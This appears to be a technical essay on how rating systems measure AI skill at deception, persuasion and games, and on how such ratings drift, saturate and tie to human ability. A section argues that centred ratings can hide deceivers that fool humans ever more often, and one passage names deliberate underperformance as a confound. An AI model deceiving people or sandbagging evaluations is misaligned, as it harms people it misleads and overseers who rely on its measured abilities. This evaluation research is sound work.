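A deception rating of 1600 this year may not represent the same skill as 1600 last year, because game results determine only the gaps between ratings, not the level of the whole scale. Chess players use "inflation" for a rise in ratings without a matching rise in ability, and "deflation" for a fall in ratings without a matching fall in ability.

### How the scale drifts

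In a running system such as Elo, games between players with the same K only transfer points between them, so the total changes only when somebody joins or leaves. Suppose a player rated 1200 joins a club of 60 others, improves, and retires with a rating of 1800. The extra 600 points came from the other members, whose ratings are now 10 points lower on average although they play as well as before. A newcomer whose first rating is too high raises the established players' ratings, because they win the surplus points.

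The zero point of a Bradley-Terry leaderboard can move from year to year, even though the leaderboard doesn't carry points forward. If analysts set the average rating to 1500 each year, an unchanged model's rating falls whenever above-average models join or below-average ones leave.

The first weeks of Chatbot Arena show how large this effect can be. Every model started at 1000, and the average stayed there. On LMSYS's first leaderboard, published on May 3, 2023, the open model Vicuna-13B ranked first with 1169. One week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) gave it 1083. In between, GPT-4, Claude, GPT-3.5 and one weaker model had joined. The three strong newcomers were a combined 653 points above 1000, so the other ten models had to average about 65 points below 1000. Vicuna's 86-point fall is therefore not evidence that it had become worse.

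Competitors can also inflate their ratings by beating weak or failing opponents, as agents did in the first stage of the *MINDGAMES* competition. The organisers reset all ratings before the final stage, which removed this inflation but also means that ratings from the two stages can't be compared.

### Deflation in chess

In 2023, the international chess federation, FIDE, asked the statistician Jeff Sonas to check its ratings. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) found that over five years, players with a 200-point lead had scored 68%, instead of the 76% that FIDE's table predicts. That score corresponds to a lead of about 130 points. At the bottom of the scale, players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1400, instead of the expected 8%. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were about 60% as large as the published ratings implied.

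Sonas blames the formula for first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in their first 15 games, so their first ratings were probably too low. Those who started above 2000 lost points, so theirs were probably too high. The points that established players lost to the first group were roughly balanced by the points they gained from the second. Then FIDE made it easier to get a rating, and the lowest starting ranges became the most common. Underrated beginners took points from their opponents, who became underrated and took points from others.

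FIDE corrected the scale on March 1, 2024. Everyone with a rating R between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase:

New rating = R + 0.4 × (2000 − R)

When FIDE raised its lower chess ratings in 2024, a rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 1900 became 1940. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) confirms the date and the new minimum rating of 1400. Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports that the change affected about 350,000 players. To slow future deflation, the formula for first ratings now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. These draws act as a prior, like those that keep an unbeaten model's rating finite.

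In simulations, Sonas found that this correction would remove about two thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. Seven months after the change, the blogger vladchess found in *FIDE rating changes* (2024) that the average rating of established players had fallen by another 3 points. This small drop could reflect a real decline in skill as well as deflation.

Game results can show that a scale has stretched, but not whether a 2200 player in 2024 is stronger than a 2200 player was in 2010, because today's players can't play against the players of 2010 as they were then. Sonas relies on indirect evidence. The number of players rated at least 2200 was between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, although the full list grew enormously. Sonas thinks more of the newcomers must have reached that strength. This is plausible, but it assumes that a boom in beginners eventually produces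 more masters.

In Sonas's data, individual players also inflated their ratings by taking points from much weaker opponents. Under FIDE's 400-point rule, a lead of more than 400 points counts as 400, for which the expected score is 92%. A top player with a K of 10 therefore gains 0.8 points for beating an opponent 800 points weaker, where the uncapped formula would give 0.1. In 2010 and 2011, players rated between 2400 and 2799 scored more than 95% in about 17,000 games where the rule applied, so they gained at least 0.3 points per game on average. By 2022 and 2023 their score had fallen to 92.1%, and their average gain was close to zero.

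FIDE has changed the rule repeatedly. In 2022 it limited the benefit to one game per tournament, and in March 2024 it removed that limit. Since October 1, 2025, the cap has not applied to players rated 2650 or higher, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. The same win can therefore change a player's rating by different amounts in different years.

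### When deceivers and detectors improve together

Drift is a nuisance in chess ratings, but in ratings of deception it can hide a growing danger. Suppose each new generation of models is 100 points better than the last at both deceiving and detecting deception. Deceivers and detectors start out evenly matched, and evaluators set the average rating to 1500 in each generation.

| Deceivers | Wins against current detectors | Rating centred on current opponents | Wins against first-generation detectors | Rating on the first generation's scale |
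|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 50% | 1500 | 50% | 1500 |
| One generation later | 50% | 1500 | 64% | 1600 |
| Two generations later | 50% | 1500 | 76% | 1700 |
| Three generations later | 50% | 1500 | 85% | 1800 |
| Four generations later | 50% | 1500 | 91% | 1900 |

The centred rating stays flat as deceivers and detectors improve together, but people don't improve. If people are about as good at spotting deception as the first generation of detectors, they go from catching half of the deceivers to catching one in eleven.

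The conclusion doesn't depend on people's starting rating. If people are rated 200 points above the first detectors, deceivers fool them 24% of the time at first and 76% of the time four generations later. Here too, the deceivers' odds of success grow tenfold.

A centred rating can fall while the danger to people grows. If detectors gain 150 points per generation and deceivers gain 100, then after four generations deceivers win only 24% of games against current detectors, but still 91% against the original ones. The Among Us and Mafia studies disagree about whether deception or detection is improving faster. The answer matters to a company that screens its messages with the newest detector, but for someone who reads a message unaided, only the improvement in deception matters.

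The example assumes that a 100-point gain against new detectors is also a 100-point gain against old ones. A deceiver that has learned to exploit the weaknesses of recent detectors may do worse against older ones, or against people. Evaluators therefore need to test new deceivers directly against the old detectors.

### Keeping the scale in place

Language models have an advantage over chess players here. If evaluators keep a model's weights, prompts and software, it can play next year exactly as it plays today. This makes it possible to use an old model as a fixed anchor:

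1. Choose a detector whose weights are public, and store it with its prompts, settings and the rules of the game.
2. Fix its detection rating permanently, for example at 1500.
3. Fix the role advantage h at its first-year value as well, so that it can't absorb an improvement shared by all deceivers.
4. Have every new deceiver play the anchor, and calculate its rating from those games. If h is zero, a deceiver that wins 76% of them has a rating of 1700, however good the other new models are.

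A scale with a single anchor model depends on that model's particular weaknesses. The anchor also becomes less informative as new deceivers come close to winning every game against it. A frozen pool of several opponents helps with the first problem, but new deceivers eventually come close to winning every game against the pool too.

To keep the games competitive, each new generation of deceivers plays both the current detectors and the previous ones. The evaluators then add up the rating gaps, but the errors add up too. With 400 games per pairing, comparing the original detectors with the deceivers of four generations later takes a chain of seven pairings, or 2,800 games, and gives a margin of error of about 92 points either way. Playing 400 games directly between the two would give a margin of about 59 points and wouldn't rely on the assumption that odds multiply along a chain.

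Evaluators can combine the two approaches by using Bradley-Terry to refit all ratings from past and present games together. Every link then contributes to the result, and new games can correct old ratings. If a model that seemed average last year turns out to be strong, last year's wins against it count for more. Published ratings can therefore change, so evaluators should state the date of the fit.

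Bradley-Terry assumes that each competitor's skill is constant. Two other methods let it change. Whole-History Rating, which Rémi Coulom developed for players of the board game Go, gives each player a rating for every date on which they played. It looks for the rating curves that best explain all the results, but subtracts a penalty for each change:

Penalty = (change in rating)² / (2 × w² × time between games)

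Here w is the typical change over one unit of time. If w is 50 points and the unit is a year, the model penalizes a 50-point change lightly over a year but heavily over a week. TrueSkill Through Time applies the same idea to TrueSkill. It estimates the mean and standard deviation of each player's skill in each period and passes information forwards and backwards in time, so a player's later results also improve the estimate of their earlier skill.

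These methods suit players who learn, but they add nothing for a model with fixed weights, because its skill doesn't change. They also can't detect an improvement that all players share. If every player in a pool became 100 points better overnight, their results against each other would stay the same, and because the methods penalise changes in rating, they would estimate that nobody had changed.

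### When an old model changes or disappears

All four methods depend on old models staying available and unchanged. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, update it without notice or change the instructions it receives.

| Method | The old model is no longer available | The old model changes silently | The old model gets a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | New models can't play it, so only old games hold the scale | If it improves, all the others seem to get worse | A more suspicious detector makes new deceivers look weaker |
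| Overlapping generations | The chain breaks if no other model played in both generations | The error carries over to every later generation | The same error, unless each prompt counts as a separate competitor |
| Refitting all games | Its old games still count, but may come from different rules or judges | One rating averages two different models | One rating averages two different setups |
| Skill over time | Its estimate gets more uncertain every year | A sudden jump looks like a gradual change | A change of prompt looks like a change in skill |

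Suppose a company improves an anchor detector by 60 points in June without announcing it. A deceiver that scored 1700 in May would score 1640 in July. A new deceiver 60 points stronger than that one would also score 1700, and evaluators would wrongly conclude that deception had stopped improving.

An automatic update also caused Chatbot Arena to pool two versions of GPT-4. On June 27, 2023, OpenAI's service replaced the March version with the June one. To check the March version's 49-point lead, LMSYS put it back online and collected 1,000 new votes. It still did well, which suggests that at least some of the gap was real. LMSYS could run this test only because OpenAI still offered the March version.

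Evaluators can detect unannounced changes in anchors by keeping at least three and having them play each other regularly. If one changes, its results against the others will shift, while the others' results against each other stay the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as 50 points in one of two evenly matched anchors, evaluators would need nearly 800 games between them before the change and as many after it. Storing the anchors' weights prevents the problem, which is a strong reason to use open-weight models as anchors even if they aren't the best detectors.

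Under its April 2026 rules, the public leaderboard Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series comes out, or when several developers offer cheaper and better ones. Developers have to keep a listed model available for only 30 days after launch, and they may choose its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. These rules make sense for a site that helps people choose a chatbot, but they let Arena and developers remove the old models that would connect one year's ratings to the next.

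### How Arena has moved its scale

Arena, the largest leaderboard for language models, has changed its zero point and its scoring several times since 2023. The March version of GPT-4 scored 1274 in May 2023 and 1201 in December, a fall of 73 points. In those months the leaderboard added dozens of models and switched from a running Elo score to a Bradley-Terry model, so the fall has no single cause.

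An early version of the Bradley-Terry code anchored the scale by fixing Meta's LLaMA-13B at 800. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) had given that model 826 under the old method. Moving an anchor from 826 to 800 lowers every other score by 26 points without changing the gaps between models. The anchor later became Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, fixed at 1114. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* used it to compare scores from different periods up to July 2025. The leaderboard's changelog, which starts that month, lists no later change of anchor.

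Fixing Mixtral's score makes scores from different periods comparable, as LMArena argues, but only partly, because it fixes the zero point and not the prompts or the voters. If users start to send harder prompts, and Mixtral handles these worse than newer models do, the newer models' scores will rise even though the models haven't changed.

LMArena describes a similar case in its own analysis. On May 27, 2025, it launched a new version of its site that let users vote and then ask two newly chosen models a follow-up question. About 30% of votes in the new data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answers came from other Gemini models, so the shift reflected a change in the test conditions.

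Changes to the scoring can also move models relative to one another. LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control" in August of that year. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists, so that the ratings estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same style. On hard prompts, this moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third. Arena lists these later changes in its changelog:

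| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Limits how often the same prompt counts | Removes about 10% of votes |
| July 23, 2025 | Gives more weight to contests between models that appear less often | Wider margins of error and more ties |
| January 13, 2026 | Applies its vote filters more consistently | Minimal changes in rank, with larger score changes where votes are few |
| May 12, 2026 | Adds votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests, and corrects for two biases in them | Slight shifts in scores as older votes of this kind are added |
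| July 12, 2026 | Counts only votes from July 1 onwards for Claude Fable 5 on four specialised leaderboards | Replaces that model's earlier scores there |

The two biases in the May entry were a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. The new votes also came with longer and harder prompts, and correcting for those biases doesn't adjust for this change.

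Despite these changes, the scale seems to have been fairly steady during 2026. On February 11, Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings*, an automatic copy of the leaderboard, listed two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in the top places at 1505 and 1503, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. In late November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, listed Claude Opus 4.6 eighth at 1503 and Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527. Because the older model's score barely moved, the 22-point rise at the top is probably not inflation. The rise is also small, since a 24-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 means that Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 53% of votes between them.

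## Do ratings really never top out?

The rating scale has no maximum. The formula turns any win rate below 100% into a finite rating, which grows without limit as the win rate approaches 100%. But ratings may still level off, because whether a better model wins more often depends on the game, the opponents and the judge.

### A fixed test on the same scale

Fixed tests can use an open scale too. The Rasch model, which dates from 1960, treats each exam question as an opponent whose strength is its difficulty, d:

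P(model i answers question q correctly) = si / (si + dq)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the opposing model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from this one by considering only questions that exactly one of two models gets right. The odds that the first model was the one that got it right equal the ratio of its strength to the second model's, however hard the question is.

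If all the questions are equally difficult, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 4.6, which puts the model 798 rating points above the questions. A score of 98% puts it 676 points above them. Raising the score from 98% to 99% thus adds 122 points, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 7. A model with a perfect score, like an unbeaten model, has no finite rating.

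The two approaches can give similar rankings. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) scored 61 model configurations on a safety test with both Bradley-Terry and a model related to the Rasch model, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.81. Only the second method could estimate how hard each prompt was.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to whole benchmarks. It used 1,324 published scores to estimate a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single benchmark would have saturated too soon to show such a long trend.

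The scale still depends on hard tests. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. The evaluation organisation METR has had a similar problem with its "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The time horizon has no maximum, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. A critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, points out that the set has 228 tasks but too few long ones.

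A rating contest faces the same limit, except that it needs strong opponents instead of hard questions.

### The cost of winning too often

Suppose a model plays n games against an opponent whose rating is known exactly, and its true win rate is p. The standard error of its estimated rating is approximately:

Standard error = 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The table shows the result for 1,000 games.

| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Expected losses | Standard error in rating points |
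|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 11 |
| 90% | 382 | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 798 | 10 | 55 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 1 | 174 |

In the last row, the estimate depends on one or two games. A single extra loss would lower the estimated lead from 1,200 points to 1,079. The model also has a 37% chance of losing no games, which would leave it without a finite estimate. Reducing the standard error to 11 points would take about 250,000 games.

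Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran into this problem when they rated programs trained to play Connect Four against a solver that plays perfectly. The weakest program with a finite rating was almost 1,200 points below the solver, and several that never won a game received ratings of minus infinity. To fix this, they made versions of the solver weakened to many different levels, so that every program had opponents near its own strength.

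They could do this because they already had a perfect player to weaken. Evaluators rating the strongest deceiver need better detectors than they have. New models may supply them. This is an advantage over fixed tests, because nobody has to write harder questions. But if one model is far ahead, evaluators can't measure its lead precisely until the others improve.

The highest-rated chess model in *Game Arena* is 1,325 points above the lowest, a gap that implies odds of about 2,000 to 1 in its favor. Each pair played only 40 games, so nearly all the evidence for the size of that gap comes from games with models rated in between. In the project's poker contest, GPT-5.2 beat its nine rivals in 57% to 76% of matches, and results in that range are much more informative about the size of a rating gap.

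Evaluators might also strengthen an old opponent by giving it more time to think. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that about 15 times as much computing power during play could make up for a tenfold reduction in training. Extra thinking time may help less with detecting deception, since models that reason at length had little advantage at detection in the Among Us study.

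### When players reach perfection

Jones's main experiment shows what happens as players approach perfect play. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them, and had the versions play each other. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

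On every board, models with very little training played no better than chance. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, before levelling off at zero, the rating of perfect play. On larger boards, the gap between random and perfect play was wider, and each one-step increase in board size raised the computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Ratings can therefore rise further on a larger board, but they still reach a ceiling.

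Engels and colleagues expect a similar curve when they compare language models' skill at a particular game with their general ability. As general ability increases, they expect skill to stay flat while models can't play the game at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once models have mastered the game.

Engels and colleagues tested this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. They had language models write programs to play the game, then played the programs against each other. The ratings showed all three phases, with some deviations among the weaker models, and levelled off once the models wrote programs that played the best strategy.

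The curve is flat at both ends, so a flat trend alone doesn't show whether models have mastered a game or haven't started to learn it. Neumann and Gros could tell which was true for Connect Four because their largest programs came within 10 points of the perfect solver, but no such solver exists for free conversation.

Strong chess players can become hard to tell apart because they draw so often. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), AlphaZero drew a larger share of its games against itself when it had more time to think. Many people believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, although nobody has proved it.

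Testers can separate strong chess programs by starting them from unbalanced positions. A post on the TalkChess forum, *Testing depend largely on good Openings*, reports that the top five programs on one list were within four rating points of each other when they started from balanced positions. It predicts that unbalanced positions could widen a four-point gap to forty or more. In *COMPLETED*, forum member Modern Times describes a tournament in which about 93% of games were draws, compared with 58% in a run from unbalanced positions. These tests are informal, but they show how the choice of starting position can hide differences in skill.

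### Ceilings below perfect play

Errors, chance and poor judging can lower the win rate of a model that would otherwise win every game. The table shows the largest rating lead the better of two competitors could have in four cases.

| What limits the results | Highest possible score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| Technical errors cost the better model 1% of its games | 99% | 798 |
| The judge reverses 23% of verdicts at random | 77% | 210 |
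| Pure chance decides half of the games | 75% | 191 |
| 93% of games end in a draw | 53.5% | 24 |

Combining games into longer matches can raise the limit on the measured lead, while playing more single games only makes the measurement more precise. A player that wins 75% of single games wins about 97% of best-of-eleven matches, a lead of 580 points. Rating points therefore depend on what counts as one contest, so evaluators shouldn't compare ratings from single games with ratings from long matches.

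*Game Arena* reduces the role of luck in poker by playing each sequence of deals twice, with the models swapping seats and cards. It still used 20,000 hands for each pair of models. Organisers of deception games could similarly have each model play the same roles from the same starting situations.

GPT-4o disagreed with human verdicts on persuasiveness 23% of the time, as the table shows. A judge that errs more often as the arguments improve would be worse than one with a constant error rate. If both debaters argue better than the judge can follow, the verdict is close to random. A new model could then be far more persuasive than the last without gaining any rating points.

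Social deduction games avoid this problem because the rules determine who wins, but the rules can also impose limits. In the version of Among Us used by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, an impostor that could reliably stay hidden until the 50-step limit would gain nothing from learning to lie better. Mafia has a similar loophole if the deceiver can keep a discussion going forever, and Brand (2026) notes in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* that a version for machines has to prevent this.

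### What would perfect deception achieve?

For simple versions of Mafia, mathematicians have calculated the result of perfect play. Suppose one Mafia member faces six villagers and there is no detective. If the villagers draw lots each day to decide whom to vote out, and lose another player each night, the Mafia member survives the first vote with probability 6/7, the second with probability 4/5 and the third with probability 2/3:

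6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 48/105, or about 46%

As Brand explains, *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010) showed that neither side can improve on this result if the other plays perfectly. The deceiver's lies, however good, make no difference to villagers who ignore the discussion and draw lots. These villagers would win no more often even if the Mafia member confessed. So although they play perfectly in the mathematical sense, they would be useless opponents for measuring deception.

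This makes Mafia without a detective very different from Hex, where perfect play is far stronger than random play. In Mafia without a detective, skill at talking matters only because players respond to what they hear. A deceiver can win more than 46% of games against villagers who believe its lies, and villagers can hold it below 46% if it gives itself away. A high deception rating in this game therefore measures how well a model exploits its opponents' mistakes.

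Adding a detective gives the villagers real information to share. Brand worked out the best strategy for both sides when there is one of each special role. With an odd number of players, the Mafia member's chance of winning falls to roughly one divided by that number, or about 14% with seven players. The villagers use cryptography to let the detective guide the vote anonymously, and the Mafia member's best response is to behave like an ordinary villager. Language models in an open discussion play nothing like this, so the calculation shows that a ceiling exists but not how close the models are to it.

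*SocialGym* (2026) measures a more practical reference point by having all the players act at random. In the hidden-role game Chameleon, the deceiving side has a 200-point advantage under random play, and the models add another 138 points on average. Subtracting the random-play result removes the advantage the rules give one side, but it doesn't show how much better a perfect deceiver could do.

### The case for open-ended games

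Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that Among Us should stay useful much longer than most benchmarks because it is "far from equilibrium". Players who are far from equilibrium make mistakes that better opponents can exploit. The best impostors in their study won only about 60% of their games, so a stronger deceiver could win many more.

Their other argument is that multiplayer games set no ceiling on sophistication. This is plausible of behaviour, because a model can always invent a more elaborate lie. But a rating is based on results, which can stop changing while the lies become more sophisticated. This can happen if deceivers and detectors improve together, or if both approach the equilibrium, where the rules determine how often each side wins.

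A contest can also run out of strong enough opponents long before anyone plays perfectly. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games in Foaster's first Werewolf tournament, so a much better deceiver could hardly have scored higher against the same models. *Game Arena* claims in its abstract that head-to-head play prevents saturation, but in its conclusion only that it "mitigates" saturation. The weaker claim is right, provided new opponents keep arriving.

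### Is there a limit to persuading people?

A measure of belief has a maximum. A listener who starts at 70 on a 100-point scale can move up only 30 points, and no persuader can convince more than 100% of listeners. Current models are well below these limits. Even in the quiz experiment, Claude got listeners to choose a wrong answer less than half the time.

The practical ceiling may be much lower, because no argument will change some people's minds. Suppose 30% of comparisons between two persuaders involve such listeners, and chance decides those comparisons. Even a persuader that wins all the remaining comparisons can win only 85% overall, which limits its lead to 301 rating points. Nobody can calculate perfect persuasion the way they can calculate perfect play in Mafia, so evaluators have to look for this limit experimentally.

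The reason for a limit affects how worrying it is. If no argument can move people further on an issue, a flat persuasion rating accurately reflects that more skill won't convince them. If the contest format causes the limit, the same rating is falsely reassuring. For example, a contest with Hackenburg and colleagues' restrictions on length and speed would have shown the AI and the coached debaters as equals, although the AI was more persuasive without those restrictions.

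### How to tell why ratings have stopped rising

Evaluators should first check whether the newest models win nearly every game. If they do, the ratings are too uncertain to show that improvement has stopped, and adding stronger opponents would help more than playing extra games.

If the results aren't lopsided, evaluators can make the contest harder and have old and new models play it again. They could add a detective, give detectors more evidence, or choose listeners who know more about the subject. Such changes can have large effects. In *Game Arena*, rule changes in Werewolf lowered the villagers' win rate from 73% to 57%. If a harder version separates models that had seemed equal, the original contest didn't show a real difference between them.

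Evaluators can also vary how long the deceiver may think. If extra thinking no longer helps in the original game but still helps in the harder one, the model can evidently use the extra time, so the original game has probably reached its limit. If extra thinking helps in neither game, the evidence is weaker, because the model may be unable to use the extra time.

Measuring how a model plays can reveal differences that its win rate doesn't. *QUACK* (2026) checks players' statements in a game where Geese try to identify hidden Ducks. GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as the Geese, more than any other model, but 16.4% of its claims about locations were false and 12.1% of its accusations had no support in what it had seen or heard. A later model could avoid all these mistakes without winning many more games.

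If new models do no better than old ones in several harder contests, with strong opponents and more time to think, their ability has probably levelled off. But evaluators still need to rule out reluctance to lie and deliberate underperformance, because either could keep a model's results flat in every version of the game.

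## How can a rating be tied to human ability?

A list of ratings among models would look the same whether those models could fool one person in ten or nine in ten. Game results fix only the gaps between the competitors who played, and people rarely play in these contests. To put people on the same scale, evaluators need results that connect people and models. There are three ways to get them:

1. People and models play each other in one pool.
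2. Models play opponents, usually programs, whose ratings come from games with people.
3. People and models attempt the same tasks or face the same judges without ever meeting.

Having AI systems play people directly gives the most trustworthy link between ratings and human ability, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers have tried all three methods in chess and competitive programming, where many people already have ratings.

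### Chess: borrowing a scale from engines

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tied language models' ratings to those of human players through Komodo Dragon 1, a chess program with 25 skill levels. The lowest level is rated about 250 on the chess.com scale, and each further level adds about 125 points. The researchers held these ratings fixed, had each model play at least 33 games, and found the rating that best explained its results. They then added 35 points because the models always played Black, which is a slight disadvantage.

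The best model rated this way, OpenAI's o3 with low reasoning effort, reached a rating of 758. The average chess.com user is rated 611, and the top player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2839. By the rating formula, o3 would score about 70% against the average user.

The 758 rating depends on which levels o3 played. It scored 71.9% against level 5, which alone would imply a rating of about 950, and 3.0% against level 10, which alone would imply about 810. Both are above 758, so o3 must have done worse than its rating predicts against some of the weaker levels. Technical failures are a likely reason, because Kolasani and colleagues kept games with timeouts and similar errors in these results. Such failures lower a model's score most against opponents it would otherwise beat.

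A more current leaderboard, chessbenchllm, uses the scale of another chess site, Lichess. Its anchors include Maia, a family of neural networks that imitate people of a given strength. These were some of its ratings in November 2026, with each model's reasoning effort in brackets:

| Model | Rating on the Lichess scale | 95% interval | Games | Estimated FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 2132 |
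| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 1763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | none |

The last column converts Lichess ratings into FIDE ratings, using a survey of players. The survey covers only Lichess ratings from 1715 to 2500, so o3 has no estimate. The site's author calls the conversions rough and predicts that the models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

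One anchor is a program that moves at random. Its rating is fixed at 400, rather than measured, because Lichess gives no lower rating. Kolasani and colleagues measured a random player at −122 on the chess.com scale, more than 700 points below the average user. If 400 is too high, the weakest models' ratings are probably too high as well.

Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives a third figure for o3, an "estimated human rating" of 1686, from the Game Arena chess contest of August 2025. The three figures of 758, 1334 and 1686 come from different scales and test conditions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. According to the notes to the LLM Chess leaderboard, ratings from different player pools, such as chess.com and FIDE, aren't comparable. The claim that a model "plays like a person rated 1500" therefore means little unless the evaluator names the pool.

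### Why engine ratings drift from human ones

The link between a rating and human ability can fail badly. On Lichess, the same chess model, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), had a rating of 2299 when it played mostly other programs and 2895 when it played only people, according to Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Lichess (Blitz)*. A difference of 596 points between two players would normally mean odds of 31 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated one.

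The paper's explanation is that people on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games connect the two pools of players. Ratings can inflate in one pool and deflate in the other without anyone noticing. An estimate of this model's strength against people, based on its games against programs, would have been about 600 points too low.

Engines and people also make different mistakes. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that the weaker levels of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, still look far ahead but sometimes choose a worse move by design. A person of similar strength may not see the threat. A model could learn to exploit one kind of mistake and not the other, so beating the engine would be weak evidence that it could beat the person. Stockfish's published levels also come from games between versions of the engine, and they vary with the hardware, software version and time allowed.

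*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between two sets of ratings for 24 chess engines, one from games among the engines and one from outside anchors. The correlation was 0.94 for the 12 engines that the anchors could measure properly. This is good evidence that the two methods rank the engines in a similar order. But a correlation can't show that the ratings are at the same level, because adding 600 points to every rating in one set would leave it unchanged.

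### Programming contests: the same problems for everyone

Codeforces, a website that has run programming contests since 2010, gives its users ratings similar to those in chess. A model can get a rating on this scale without an opponent by attempting problems that people have already faced.

One method uses contest rankings. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) worked out where a model's score would have placed it in each contest, then found the rating that made those places most likely, given the human contestants' known ratings. When tested on real people's results, the method recovered their ratings. It put o3 among the top 200 active participants in the world.

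*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats each problem as an opponent, as the Rasch model does. Codeforces rates problems and people on the same scale, so a model's successes and failures on the problems give it a rating comparable to a person's. Without outside tools, OpenAI's o4-mini-high reached 2116, in the top 1.5% of contestants. Its reported ratings with tools such as a terminal and a search engine were above 2700, in the top 0.1%.

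Software around a model can also raise its rating. *Solvita* (2026) placed AI agents in the official standings of 12 contests. All three models passed 3000 with the agent software and reached 2700 to 2850 without it.

A human-equivalent rating can suggest a balance of skills that the model doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues found that people's ratings were fairly consistent across types of problem, while the models' varied much more. o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level in combinatorics, but at only about 1500 on problems where a program has to exchange messages with the judging system. A model could be just as uneven at deception, writing a fraudulent email as well as an expert but giving itself away under live questioning.

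The human baseline may also be changing, because some recent "human" ratings may reflect help from AI. Codeforces banned AI tools during contests in September 2024, but nobody supervises the contestants or enforces the rule, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Participants in an online deception trial could also get help from AI by pasting suspicious messages into a chatbot.

### Above the best human

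In March 2026 an AI system called GrandCode came first in three live Codeforces contests, halfbuilt reports. At that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a system described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) scored 535.4 out of 600, more than any human contestant. It worked during the event with the same time limits, internet restrictions and submission platform as the human contestants.

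These are strong comparisons because people and machines did the same tasks under nearly the same conditions. But if a system always comes first, its results give only a minimum rating.

Evaluators can extend the scale by having stronger systems play weaker ones. In chess, *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives Carlsen's FIDE rating as 2831 and Stockfish's estimated rating as 3642. If both ratings were on one scale, the 811-point gap would mean that Stockfish scores about 99% against Carlsen. But Stockfish's rating comes from a list of engines, so the 99% is an extrapolation rather than a measured result. It assumes that the human and engine scales match and that odds multiply along the chain of opponents between the two players. The prediction may be roughly right for chess, where nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

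For deception, precision at the top of the scale matters less. If a model already fools the best human detectors 91% of the time, another 400 points would raise that to 99%, and a decision-maker would probably act on either figure. Extrapolating is much more dangerous when no people have been tested, because then even the starting point is a guess.

### How errors add up along the chain

A FIDE estimate for a language model relies on three links: the model's games against the engines, the engines' ratings on Lichess, and the conversion from Lichess to FIDE. If each link has an independent standard error of 30 points, the total is:

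√(30² + 30² + 30²) = 52 points

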